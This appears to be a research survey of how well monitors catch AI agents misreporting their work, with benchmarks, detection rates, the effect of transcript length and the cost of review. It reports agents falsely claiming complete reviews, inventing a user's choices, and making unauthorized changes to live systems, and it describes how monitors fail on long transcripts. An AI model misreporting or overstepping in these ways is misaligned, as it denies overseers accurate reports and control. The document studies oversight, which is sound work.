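| Faithful claims wrongly flagged | 2.2% (42 of 1,872) | 4.2% (78 of 1,872) |
| Flags that were correct | 90.9% | 78.7% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

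F1 combines the share of flags that are correct (precision, P) with the catch rate (recall, R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

FaithDetector's F1 is 88.9% for unfaithful claims, from 2 × 0.909 × 0.870 / (0.909 + 0.870), and 97.2% for faithful claims. Macro-F1, the unweighted average of the two, is 93.06%. This average makes FaithDetector look better than its F1 for unfaithful claims alone, because faithful claims are common and easier to label correctly. Its lead of 12.6 points over the one-line request is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 9.7 to 15.5.

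FaithDetector caught one report in which the agent said it had built a list with "infinite scroll", although the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. The one-line request did not flag that report. In one false alarm, FaithDetector flagged a claim that an installation command had created a file, because the agent hadn't looked at the file afterwards. But the file hadn't existed before, the command had succeeded, and the command normally creates that file.

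The paper doesn't break down the misses by category or transcript length, so the catch rate for small alterations could be much lower than the overall 87%. Wrong quantities and wrong sources made up about 4% of the challenged claims. If they made up the same share of the test, they accounted for about 20 of the 484 unfaithful claims. FaithDetector missed 63 claims in total, so it could have missed all 20 and still caught 87% overall.

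### How the labels were made

Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random and took one report from each where they could. After they removed reports that were out of scope or unclear, 435 remained. One researcher labeled the claims against the transcript and another verified the labels. This is weaker than having two people label the claims independently, which would also have shown how often they agreed.

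Claims counted as unfaithful if the transcript contradicted them or if they went beyond it. The absence of a test didn't by itself make a claim unfaithful. When the evidence was missing or inconclusive, the claim stayed unresolved.

Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained unfaithful claims. Of those 162, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. The true share for this sample could be higher, because some claims stayed unresolved and the researchers may not have extracted every claim. The developers in SWE-chat were early adopters working on public code, so the rate may differ inside companies.

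The detection test left out the unresolved claims, which are the ones a detector would have the most trouble with. It also scored detectors only on claims the researchers had labeled. Flagging any other sentence seems not to have lowered a detector's score, and an unfaithful claim the researchers overlooked didn't count as a miss. Both choices probably make the results look somewhat better than what a user would see in practice.

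### Counting the lines an agent read

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, a test that avoids most of the labeling by using a question that code can answer. Agents had to review between 100 and 519 files and write a short brief. The five tasks included a security audit, a check of mathematical proofs and a plan for a software team's next weeks of work.

Before the runs, a program found every line that appeared in only one of a task's files. If such a line later appeared in a tool's output, the agent must have received at least that part of the file. This held whether the agent had opened the file, found the line with a search or left the reading to another agent. A file's name in a directory listing didn't count as receiving any of its contents.

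The judge (Claude Opus 4.8) received the resulting list of files instead of the transcript. Its only task was to determine whether the report claimed a complete review, disclosed the gap or did neither.

| Result | Runs | Share of all 1,140 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Something from every file reached the agent | 366 | 32.1% |
| Files were missing, and the report admitted it | 152 | 13.3% |
| Files were missing, and the report didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% |
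| Files were missing, and the report claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% |

The review was therefore incomplete in 774 runs (67.9%), and the report was misleading in 622 of those (80.4%). In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 reported that it had read all 240 proofs in full after opening only one. Other reports were misleading but contained no false statements. For example, GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had never received the contents of 85 of them.

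The judge assessed each incomplete run eight times and gave the same verdict every time on 91% of them. Most disagreements were about whether a report had claimed full coverage or only failed to mention the gap, and both count as misleading. Consistency doesn't prove that the verdicts were right, but the question left for the judge was fairly simple.

The rates apply to demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues used large sets of files partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior, so agents probably leave fewer gaps in everyday work. However, a file counted as read if the agent had read a single line, and in 17.8% of the runs that passed, the agent had read less than half of the lines. Some of those reports claimed a full reading, so the study probably undercounts overclaims.

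The researchers had hidden serious defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of these defects, compared with 32% for agents that had received something from every file.

In a further experiment, requiring agents to split the work with other agents raised average file coverage from 87% to 97%. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share with misleading reports rose from 81% to 94%. The agent that writes the report may not know which files its helpers skipped.

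Counting lines can't show whether the agent described them correctly. In a follow-up, a model was asked whether a proof with one faulty step was sound. In some runs it approved the proof, and its report restated the faulty step in its correct form. It also wrote that every step had a justification, although the faulty one had none. A program would confirm that the model had received the file, but to catch the error, a monitor would have to compare the restated step with the original. It would need the same kind of comparison to catch a report of "15 of 16" where the record has "14 of 16".

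### Overselling in ordinary coding sessions

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) looked for a similar problem in about 8,600 real coding transcripts, some from SWE-chat and some from the research lab's own work. A judge (Claude Opus 5) collected the agent's claims and looked for evidence in the tool outputs and the agent's reasoning. A session counted as overselling if it contained a claim that would mislead a reasonable user and that either contradicted the evidence or expressed certainty about something the agent had never checked.

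| Sessions | Any overselling | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat (4,788) | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own (3,627) | 5.7% | 0.1% |

Severe cases were either flagrant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going into live use. In one case, a planning tool was meant to ask the user 16 questions but returned an empty answer each time. The agent invented the user's choices and saved them in a file that other agents would treat as final.

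The 34.7% is close to the 37% that Yang and colleagues found in the same collection, but one figure is a share of sessions, which can contain several reports, and the other is a share of individual reports. Transluce also excluded claims too minor to mislead anyone. The much lower rate in the lab's own sessions could reflect different tasks, models or users.

While the researchers refined the instructions, a second model challenged the judge's severe verdicts, and the researchers read many of those cases themselves. The figures for severe cases are therefore probably more reliable than the totals, but the study doesn't report a catch rate or a false-alarm rate for either. The researchers found that omissions were harder to detect than false statements, because the judge had to check the whole transcript to confirm that something was missing.

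### Evidence ledgers

An evidence ledger is a record that a program or model builds from a transcript so that reviewers can find the evidence for a claim without rereading it all. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes one that is a graph. Code copies the messages, tool calls and results from the transcript. A model then groups them into steps and adds links, such as "this test checked that change" or "this table supports that claim". A reviewer can start from a sentence in the report and follow the links back to the original output.

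In one of the two examples, an agent added a function to a program and tested it. It then noticed that the function didn't handle missing data properly, fixed the problem and ran a second test. The agent's final report mentioned a single passing run, while the graph showed which test had covered which behavior. However, the model that adds the graph's links can get them wrong, and the two examples don't measure whether reviewers catch more errors with the graph.

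There is better evidence that a ledger can save computing time. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) had a model turn each transcript into a ledger, a short factual account, without knowing what anyone would later ask about it. A second copy of the model then used only the ledger to judge whether the agent had broken certain rules. On rules that combined several facts, such as a ban on emailing anyone the user hadn't mentioned, its average AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.71 for the same model reading the full transcripts. The ledger did significantly better on four of eight sets of rules, with no clear difference on the other four.

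Checking eight rules took about a fifth as many tokens with a ledger as with the full transcript. Checking a single rule took slightly more tokens with a ledger, because a model had to write the ledger first.

These tests covered rules rather than reports, and the ledgers did poorly when a rule depended on the content of a message. That weakness matters for detecting subtle misrepresentation, because if the ledger records only that Priya reported 14 passes, a monitor can't tell that the agent omitted her request to hold the release. The ledger is also a model's summary, so it can contain the same kinds of errors as the report. A monitor that uses one should still check the original message before accepting a claim about what someone said.

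### What mechanical checks add

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 637 pairs of agent runs. In most pairs, one run contained a planted fault and the other was a clean version of the same run. Faults included a missing tool call, a success message changed to an error, and a claim about an action the agent never took. The other monitors in the table used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also received the full transcript.

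| Monitor | Faulty runs judged correctly | Clean runs judged wrongly | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% | +0.95 |
| Autorubric | 84% | 13% | +0.71 |
| Gandalf | 74% | 7% | +0.67 |

Having the transcript was therefore not enough. Autorubric reads it in one pass, while Sauron has to cite evidence for each claim it makes, and any claim the evidence doesn't support is discarded.

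Each run in the test came with a single question about the planted fault, such as whether the agent had performed the action it claimed, which made the fault easier to find. Sauron's paired discrimination on these invented actions was at least +0.90. The judge in Mohammadi's support desk missed 41 of 50 invented promises, but it was a much smaller model and had to find the false sentence while checking a whole run. Sauron's result shows that a good model can check such a claim when asked about it, but not how often a monitor would pick out the claim without being asked.

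The researchers also removed parts of Sauron and measured the effect on 860 decisions. The full system had an F1 of 0.96 for requirements the agent hadn't met.

| Change to Sauron | Change in F1 |
|---|---|
| Took away the transcript, leaving the final state and the agent's reply | −0.15 |
| Stopped using a model to check claims against their sources | −0.03 |
| Sent the claims that code would check to a model instead | 0.00 |

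The mechanical checks added no measurable accuracy. The test had few claims that code could check, and the model handled those well without it. Code still has the advantage of giving the same answer every time. It may also help more when a claim covers hundreds of files, as in OverclaimBench, but this experiment didn't test that.

Most of Sauron's remaining errors came from how it interpreted the requirements. It disagreed with people on 65 of the 2,586 requirements in the full set, which supplied 506 of those 860 decisions, and 62 of the disagreements were about what the requirement meant. For instance, one requirement gave a billing date as May 22, 2026. The agent had written "May 22", which people accepted and Sauron rejected.

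### Why these results look better than those for overall success

FaithDetector's results look far better than those of most judges that decide whether an agent succeeded. The table compares four results. Balanced accuracy for FaithDetector and the one-line request is calculated from their catch and false-alarm rates.

| Test | Models | What determined the right answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
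| Advani: did the agent complete the task? | Five from 2025 or earlier | Mainly the final state of the system | AUROC 0.46 to 0.64 |
| Li: did the customer-service agent succeed? | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and two others | The final state of the database | Balanced accuracy 57% to 74% |
| Yang and colleagues: one-line request | GPT-6 Astra | People who read the transcript | Balanced accuracy 78% |
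| Yang and colleagues: FaithDetector | GPT-6 Astra | People who read the transcript | Balanced accuracy 92% |

Newer models probably explain some of the difference from Advani's results, but they can't explain all of it. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 are also recent, and they did much worse than FaithDetector when Li asked them about overall success.

Checking claims one by one helped. FaithDetector and the one-line request used the same model on the same reports, but FaithDetector's detection rate for unfaithful claims was 27 percentage points higher, with about half as many false alarms. The two differed in several ways, including the list of error types and the required answer format, so it isn't clear which difference mattered most. A more specific question also helped in Mohammadi's experiment, where the same model caught more hidden faults when asked to check each step than when asked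 to judge the reply.

The labels may affect the results as much as the method does. To judge success, a model has to work out from a company's policy what the agent should have done, and the correct answer depends on a database that the model may not see. FaithDetector's labels came from the same transcript that it read, and claims that the transcript couldn't settle were left out, so a careful reader had been able to decide every claim in the test. No study has run a success judge and a claim checker on the same runs with both kinds of label, so the size of this effect is unknown.

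The two kinds of monitor also look for different problems. If an agent refunds the wrong order and reports exactly which order it refunded, the report is faithful but the task has failed. An agent can also complete the task but report a check it never made. Checking the agent's actions can also reveal problems that the outcome doesn't show. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, examined 456 customer-service runs for a phone company, of which the benchmark had marked 231 as failures. Adding a program that checked the logs for broken rules raised the number of flagged runs to 391. In one run that the benchmark had scored as a success, the agent read that a line's contract had ended and restored the line anyway.

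## How detection changes as transcripts get longer

Most of the monitors described so far read short records. Mohammadi's support-desk runs had about six steps, and 88% of the claims in LLM-AggreFact have a source shorter than 800 words. Coding agents often produce transcripts of more than 500,000 tokens, as Martin and Roger point out in *Classifier Context Rot* (2026), but earlier tests of monitors rarely used transcripts longer than 100,000 tokens.

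A longer run can affect a monitor in four ways. The monitor has more text to search for the evidence behind a claim. That evidence may be far from the claim or spread across several distant places. The final report tends to contain more claims, each of which the monitor can misjudge. And if the transcript exceeds what the monitor can read at once, a program has to cut or summarize it first. Experiments often change several of these together, which makes it hard to tell which one caused a drop in detection.

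### More claims, more false alarms

Suppose a checker wrongly flags 3% of accurate claims, catches 87% of false ones (as FaithDetector did), and makes its mistakes independently. An accurate report with n claims then gets at least one flag with probability 1 − 0.97ⁿ. If one of the n claims is false, the report escapes only when the checker misses that claim and accepts all the others. The difference between the two flag rates, which is the paired discrimination for whole reports, works out as

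(0.87 − 0.03) × 0.97ⁿ⁻¹

| Claims in the report | Accurate reports flagged | Reports with one false claim flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 88% | +0.74 |
| 10 | 26% | 90% | +0.64 |
| 40 | 70% | 96% | +0.26 |
| 100 | 95% | 99% | +0.04 |

The checker is equally good at judging single claims in every row, but at 40 claims it flags about 70% of accurate reports, so a flag on a whole report is weak evidence that it contains an error. The catch rate rises with length only because the checker raises more false alarms, some of them on reports that do contain an error.

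Even if a person reviews only the flagged claims, they would see an average of 1.17 false flags (39 × 0.03) and 0.87 correct ones in a 40-claim report with one false claim. If the monitor's mistakes cluster in certain reports, a smaller share of accurate reports would be flagged, but these averages would stay the same.

To flag only 10% of accurate 40-claim reports, the checker would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.26% per claim. Confirming a rate that low would require testing the checker on well over a thousand accurate claims. Mohammadi's 100 clean runs were too few to rule out a rate of 3.6%, and a checker with that rate per claim would flag 77% of accurate 40-claim reports.

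Longer texts also tend to contain more real errors. In *TrueBrief* (2026), summaries became less faithful as they got longer. This link between length and errors can distort tests of monitors. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that answer length alone often detected false answers as well as more sophisticated methods did. If the bad reports in a test are longer than the good ones, a monitor could score well by flagging long reports without checking their claims. Pairing each altered report with an original of the same length prevents this.

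### More text to search

Language models make more mistakes on long inputs even when the task is easy. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) tested models on deliberately simple tasks, such as copying out a series of repeated words, and performance still fell as the input grew.

Hobbs and Hinson grouped the benchmark claims by the length of the source document. GauntletScore combines several models' answers about each part of a claim. The table gives its balanced accuracy and that of its two fast readers alone.

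| Words in the source | Claims | GauntletScore | Fast reader A | Fast reader B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 | 8,524 | 80.99 | 80.20 | 80.49 |
| 200 to 399 | 11,185 | 80.17 | 78.45 | 77.62 |
| 400 to 799 | 6,056 | 75.75 | 74.17 | 73.91 |
| 800 and over | 3,555 | 77.44 | 74.71 | 74.30 |

All three did worse on longer sources, though not steadily. The mix of datasets also changes from row to row, so some of the drop may come from harder claims. In any case, 800 words is only about 1,100 tokens, and a 500,000-token transcript is more than 400 times as long.

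The test by Deng and colleagues comes closer to that scale, using novels of about 100,000 tokens. Experts labeled whether sentences in summaries were faithful, and GPT-4o judged the same sentences. Its accuracy was 52.9%, about chance, when it had the whole book, and 91.6% when it had only the 4,000-token section that the summary was about. Using only that section also cut the cost from $10.50 to $0.53.

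That gap is probably larger than it would be for a real monitor. The researchers wrote each question from one section, so they already knew where the evidence was, while a monitor would have to find it. The experts may also have judged the sentences against that same section, which would favor a checker that read nothing else. Even with the right passage, GPT-4o mini, a weaker model, reached only 64.3%.

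In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted three errors in each of 150 academic papers and varied the workload. The errors were a typing mistake, an absurd phrase, and a reversed meaning, such as "improvements" changed to "deteriorations". Gemini 3.0 Pro then had to find the errors in 60 of the papers.

| Workload | Planted errors | Found |
|---|---|---|
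| One paper at a time | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| One batch of seven papers and one of three | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| Six batches of eight papers | 144 | 4 (2.8%) |

In the last condition, the model reported errors that didn't exist, such as a "telepathic squirrel", and gave page numbers for them. A program that searched the papers for each reported phrase would have rejected these findings.

Length probably doesn't explain the collapse. The model found 15 of the 21 errors in the batch of seven papers, and one extra paper per batch should hardly matter. It also had to fetch every paper from a web address, so it may never have received most of the text. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate overload from failed retrieval. Of these errors, the reversed meanings are closest to subtle misrepresentation, and the model found 6 of 12 in the two smaller conditions.

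### Longer agent runs

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 20 language models could match human labels of "helpful", "neutral" or "wrong" for 8,509 steps in 1,000 agent runs. On the longest quarter of the runs, the models were 4 to 13 points less accurate at labeling single steps and 11 to 22 points less accurate at finding the first wrong step. Their common misses included small factual errors hidden in long texts.

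Some of that decline would happen even if length itself did not impair the judge. Agents usually take more steps on harder tasks, and a longer run gives the judge more steps to choose from when looking for the first error. These runs were also short by current standards, averaging 3 to 16 agent steps depending on the task set.

In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), judges picked the better of two runs. Their accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several did worse than guessing. But only a few pairs can have exceeded 32,000 tokens, because the longest single run had fewer than 30,000 and the averages were between about 1,200 and 6,600. Accuracy fell most for judges that read both runs together, perhaps because they had to process twice as much text.

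Martin and Roger tested much longer inputs by putting 800,000 tokens of harmless activity before transcripts in which a coding agent does something harmful. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed the harmful actions 2 to 30 times more often than in the original transcripts. A thirtyfold increase could mean a rise from 0.1% to 3% or from 1% to 30%, depending on the original miss rate.

The study tested fairly conspicuous events, not altered statements. Some of the actions were less obvious than others, but a monitor could in principle recognize each one from the step itself. An altered statement like "15 of 16 endpoints passed" looks normal on its own, so the monitor has to compare it correctly with Priya's message to catch it. Longer transcripts could well make that kind of check harder than recognizing a single step, but we can't tell how much harder from this study.

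### Evidence in the middle, or in several places

Detection depends on where the evidence appears in the transcript as well as on the transcript's length. Martin and Roger's monitors did worst when the harmful action was in the middle. With 500,000 tokens of harmless activity before the action and 100,000 after it, detection fell to 5% for a model that answered without extended reasoning. It fell much less for Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning.

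Placement in the middle of a text seems to affect fine details most. When Deng and colleagues had models summarize parts of novels, the models left out more details from the middle of a book than from its beginning or end, by up to 10 percentage points. The effect was weaker for main themes. The models were summarizing rather than checking, but a checker also has to find the details.

A monitor can also miss errors that are visible only when evidence from several places is combined, because it may stop after finding one relevant passage. Suppose Priya asks for a hold at step 210 and lifts it at step 400, but the agent's report tells the manager that the hold still applies. The message at step 210 supports the report, so the monitor has to find the later message to catch the error. Weaker judges in *Aligning Agents via Planning* made a similar mistake. When a user changed a request partway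 through a run, these judges often favored the agent that had carried out the original request.

### How misses and false alarms can grow together

A more lenient monitor misses more errors but raises fewer false alarms. Longer transcripts can increase both missed errors and false alarms, because a monitor that can't find the evidence is more likely to pass a false claim and to reject a true one.

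Suppose a checker catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 3% of accurate ones when it finds the right passage. When it doesn't, it guesses, flagging half of the false claims and half of the accurate ones. If it finds the passage 95% of the time in a short transcript, it misses 12% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of accurate ones. If it finds the passage only 60% of the time in a long transcript, it misses 26% and wrongly flags 22%.

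*Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this in a simulated banking task, where an agent reads a user's emails to find out how much the user owes friends, then pays them. The researchers lengthened the runs by adding email and file searches, and planted one of four kinds of violation. In one kind, the payee's address had one wrong letter. In another, the agent paid the wrong person for a named role. Each run with a violation had a harmless counterpart.

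A monitor scored every run from 1 to 5 for suspicion. The study's main measure was the suspicion gap:

gap = average score of runs with a violation − average score of harmless runs

The gap is the monitor's average suspicion rating for runs with a violation minus its average rating for harmless runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap narrowed as the runs got longer and was close to zero above 50,000 tokens. In some tests above 30,000 tokens it was negative, meaning that the monitor rated the harmless runs as more suspicious on average.

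The monitor's instructions may have contributed to the poor results. They told it to look for anything the user would find concerning, but they also said that a lack of explicit authorization didn't in itself make an action suspicious. A monitor could follow these instructions and still fail to flag a payment to the wrong person.

Martin and Roger found mainly missed cases, possibly because they had adjusted their prompts until each model flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts. A monitor tuned this way is unlikely to start raising many false alarms, so when it can no longer distinguish good runs from bad ones, its errors are mostly misses. The two studies also used different models and tasks, which could also explain the difference.

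### When the monitor can't read everything

Some transcripts are too large for a monitor to process. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) used models to judge runs by agents that operate a computer, and sent each run, which could be hundreds of steps long, in a single request. Several of the judge models returned errors because the request was too large, contained too many images or exceeded the context window (the most text a model can process at once).

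If a program shortens the transcript without showing an error, the monitor returns a verdict on whatever is left, and nothing indicates that text is missing. If the program keeps only the first and last 50,000 tokens of a 500,000-token transcript, the monitor doesn't receive the middle 80%. It can't confirm a true claim or refute a false one if the evidence was in that part. It should then answer "not enough evidence", but a prompt that allows only "supported" or "unsupported" forces it to guess.

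Summarizing the transcript keeps something from every part but may lose the details that matter, as relaying did in Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiment. A monitor given only the summary "Priya reported the test results and raised concerns" can't tell whether 14 or 15 endpoints passed.

Cutting the transcript into chunks keeps all the text, but a cut can separate a command from its output. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes a method that cuts at a point that keeps actions and results together, or at a fixed maximum length if no such point comes first. A model then assesses each chunk using notes carried over from earlier ones, and a final step combines the assessments.

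### Chunks and retrieval

Overlapping chunks also make it less likely that a cut will separate related passages. If each chunk has 20,000 tokens and shares 5,000 with the next, a transcript of 500,000 tokens becomes 33 chunks, and the monitor reads 660,000 tokens, only about a third more than without overlap. But checking 40 claims separately against every chunk takes 1,320 model calls. None of these studies measured how much the overlap improves detection.

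More chunks also give a false claim more chances to pass, because checkers such as MiniCheck accept a claim if any part of the source supports it. If each of the 33 chunks had an independent 1% chance of wrongly supporting an altered claim, the claim would have a 28% chance of passing (1 − 0.99³³).

Retrieving evidence for each claim avoids most of those calls. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) used a model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. For each summary sentence, a program picks the most similar sentences in the source and adds neighboring sentences on each side. A checker scores the summary sentence against each passage, and the highest score counts, as in MiniCheck.

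Wider passages usually raised the scores. On summaries of legal judgments, adding two neighbors on each side raised AlignScore's average from 0.36 to 0.64 and MiniCheck's from 0.47 to 0.60, while SummaC's hardly changed. Nobody labeled these summaries for errors, though, so the higher scores could also mean that the checkers accepted more claims whether or not they were correct.

The scores also suggest that false alarms are a serious problem on long sources. Experts wrote the summaries of science fiction stories in the same study, but MiniCheck gave them an average score of 0.19 and AlignScore 0.24, even with the wider passages. Most of these summaries would presumably fail at a threshold of 0.5. On the stories and the legal judgments, sentences that resembled many parts of the source tended to score lower than more specific sentences, probably because no single passage fully supported them.

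Retrieval can also miss what an agent's report leaves out, because the search starts from what the report contains. If the report says that 14 of 16 endpoints passed, the program should find Priya's message and the hold request within it. But if she asked for the hold in a separate message 50 steps later, nothing in the claim would lead the program there. A monitor could search separately for objections, conditions and decisions and check whether the report mentions them, but these studies didn't test that.

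### Repeated checks, reminders and ledgers

A monitor can also read the transcript at several points during a run. Martin and Roger found that more frequent checks caught more harmful actions because some checks came soon after the action. If every check starts from the beginning, ten evenly spaced checks of a 500,000-token run process 2.75 million tokens, 5.5 times as many as a single reading, although reusing stored computation can reduce the computation needed.

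Checking only recent steps is faster and sometimes works better. In *StepShield* (2026), a judge that saw the five preceding steps scored 0.59 for catching an agent's harmful actions early, compared with 0.55 when it saw the full history. It also responded in 510 milliseconds instead of 850. But the runs had at most 20 steps, the difference in scores was small, and a five-step window is of little use for checking a final report when the evidence is hundreds of steps back.

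Martin and Roger inserted an inexpensive reminder after every tool call, telling the monitor to look for harmful actions. The reminders helped it catch obvious harmful actions, but not less obvious ones with 300,000 tokens of other activity on each side. More reasoning usually helped, though not for every model and test. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on similar examples improved its results on nearly identical cases, but its gain on harder cases wasn't statistically significant.

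A ledger had a larger effect in *Paranoid Monitors*. One model extracted the relevant facts from the full run, and another gave the suspicion score from those facts alone. In runs above 50,000 tokens, the ledger raised the suspicion gap with Claude Sonnet 4.5 from near zero to more than 1.5 for most kinds of violation. It also prevented refusals. Without it, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to assess 80% to 100% of the runs with one kind of violation, apparently because it mistook the task for a request to help with a crime.

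The comparison gives the ledger an advantage because the researchers wrote a separate extraction prompt for each kind of violation. Those prompts specified what sort of fact to look for, while the ordinary monitor had only general instructions. Neutral wording also sometimes led the second model to classify a violation as harmless. The weakest model tested improved little on the harder cases.

This ledger still required one model to read the entire run at the end. Writing it during the run would avoid that, and each entry could quote recent tool output. The best available evidence is a 2026 experiment by Hills and others, summarized in *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026). An ensemble that included a monitor tracking suspicious links between code changes reduced the share of gradual attacks that went undetected, from 93% to 47%. Monitors that simply received more of the history still missed many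 of these attacks.

Nobody has measured how well such a running ledger works for checking an agent's report. The ledger's writer also has to decide what to record before knowing what the agent will claim in the report. Recording every number, request and condition with its source would be safer than writing a general summary, but it would make the ledger longer.

### Length and small misstatements

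No study seems to plant subtle misstatements in agents' reports and then vary the length of the transcript. *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization* (2026) tests whether wrong numbers, units and conditions become more common as the context grows, but it measures the writing model's mistakes, not a detector's performance. *Paranoid Monitors* varies length and changes single letters, but in payments rather than reports.

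In Xu's own experiment, seven models compared two runs of the same request and had to raise an alarm if a stated value, such as a delivery address, differed between them. The runs had 2 to 64 turns, and the value appeared halfway through each. Five of the models did about as well on the longest runs as on the shortest, or improved by up to 9 points. The other two, Mistral Small and Qwen 2.5 72B, lost up to 39 points and ended up barely better than guessing, which their results on short runs had not predicted.

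That experiment identified the exact value for the models to compare, which makes the task easier than finding one wrong number in a 40-claim report. A direct test would keep pairs of faithful and altered reports fixed while adding unrelated activity to the transcript until it reached 500,000 tokens or more. Moving the original message from the beginning to the middle and the end would separate the effect of position from that of length. Paired discrimination at each length and position would show whether a monitor still responds to the misstatement.

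## What the detection rates mean for overseeing AI at scale

Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 claims a day in their reports, and 200 of those claims (2%) are altered. In Hobbs and Hinson's benchmark test, GauntletScore caught 77.2% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 18.1% of supported ones. A checker with those rates would catch about 154 of the altered claims and miss 46. It would also flag about 1,774 of the 9,800 accurate claims, so only 8% of its 1,928 flags would be correct.

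If a person needs two minutes to review a flag, a day's flags take 64 hours, or 25 minutes for each altered claim found. Reading claims at random would take 100 minutes for each altered claim. About 0.6% of the claims that pass are altered, compared with 2% of claims before monitoring.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common errors are. The table repeats the calculation for other error rates, and for a checker with the detection and false-alarm rates that Yang and colleagues measured for FaithDetector (87% and 2.2%).

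| Altered claims in 10,000 | GauntletScore's rates: caught / false alarms | Flags that are right | FaithDetector's rates: caught / false alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 / 1,806 | 0.8% | 17 / 220 | 7% |
| 200 | 154 / 1,774 | 8% | 174 / 216 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 772 / 1,629 | 32% | 870 / 198 | 81% |
| 2,000 | 1,544 / 1,448 | 52% | 1,740 / 176 | 91% |

A flag multiplies the odds that a claim is altered. The multiplier is the catch rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which for GauntletScore is 77.2 / 18.1, or about 4.3. With 200 altered claims, the odds start at 1 to 49, and a flag raises them to 4.3 to 49, which is equivalent to the 8% probability in the table. FaithDetector's multiplier is about 40, mostly because its false-alarm rate is much lower.

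The two systems were evaluated on different tests, so the table doesn't show which is better. Neither rate was measured on subtle alterations alone, and the catch rate for those is probably lower. It's also uncertain which row of the table applies. About a fifth of the labeled claims in FaithDetector's test were unfaithful, but probably few of those were subtle alterations.

### Cheap filters and expensive checks

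One way for a team to save money is to have a cheap checker clear the claims it finds clearly supported, then run an expensive checker only on the rest. GauntletScore works this way. Its two fast readers cleared 5,911 of the 29,320 benchmark claims, and about 98.7% of those were in fact supported. The 74 they cleared by mistake were about 1% of all the unsupported claims in the test.

This is a safe filter, but the slower reader still had to check the other 80% of claims. Even if the fast readers cost nothing, the team would save only a fifth of the slow reader's cost. In general, if the cheap check costs c, the expensive one costs C, and a share s of claims goes on to the second stage, filtering costs less when

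c + sC < C

The other version sends the expensive checker only the claims that the cheap one flags. This saves much more, but the expensive checker can't catch errors that the cheap one missed. Suppose the cheap checker has GauntletScore's rates, the expensive one has FaithDetector's, and their mistakes are independent. The last row uses a hypothetical cheap filter with a lower threshold, which flags 95% of altered claims and 40% of accurate ones.

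| Setup, with 200 altered claims in 10,000 | Claims for the expensive checker | Caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap checker alone | 0 | 154 | 1,774 | 8% |
| Expensive checker alone | 10,000 | 174 | 216 | 45% |
| Cheap, then expensive | 1,928 | 134 | 39 | 77% |
| Cheap with a lower threshold, then expensive | 4,110 | 165 | 86 | 66% |

At 10 cents per expensive check, the filter in the third row saves about $807 a day but misses 40 more alterations than the expensive checker alone. If we ignore the cost of the cheap checks and the time saved on false alarms, the filter is worth using only if each missed alteration costs less than about $20. A typo in a status update may cost less than that, but a dropped condition on a release probably costs more.

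Real checkers also tend to make the same mistakes as each other, as Jev and GPT-6 Astra did, so the second stage helps less. Hobbs and Hinson, summarizing the study of those two models, write that sending uncertain claims from the cheap model to the expensive one changed the cost more than the accuracy.

### Deciding which flags to read first

Reviewers who can't read every flag need to start with the most serious ones. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), 16 language models scored 2,904 coding-agent transcripts from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic harm). The researchers had inserted failures such as exposed passwords, unauthorized deletions and ignored instructions into real sessions. The models were told which kind of failure to grade but not where it was.

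Apollo Research used two measures. The Spearman correlation shows how well a judge ranks transcripts in the right order, with 1 being a perfect ranking. The mean absolute error is the average distance between the judge's score and the reference score. A team that can review only a fixed share of transcripts needs a good ranking, while a team that raises an alarm for every score of 7 or more also needs accurate scores.

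Claude Opus 4.8 had the best ranking, with a correlation of 0.90, and the strongest judges were off by about one point on average. But Apollo Research chose two examples that show how large individual differences can be. In the first, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug also ran a full production system and made hard-to-undo changes to live data. In the second, an agent saved a website token that is meant to be public.

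| | Ran the production system | Saved the public token |
|---|---|---|
| Reference score | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |

With an alarm threshold of 7, Opus 4.8 would flag neither case and GPT-5.5 would flag both. Lowering the threshold to 5 would fix the problem for Opus 4.8, because it ranked the two cases correctly, but no threshold would separate them correctly for GPT-5.5. A threshold tuned for one judge therefore may not work for another.

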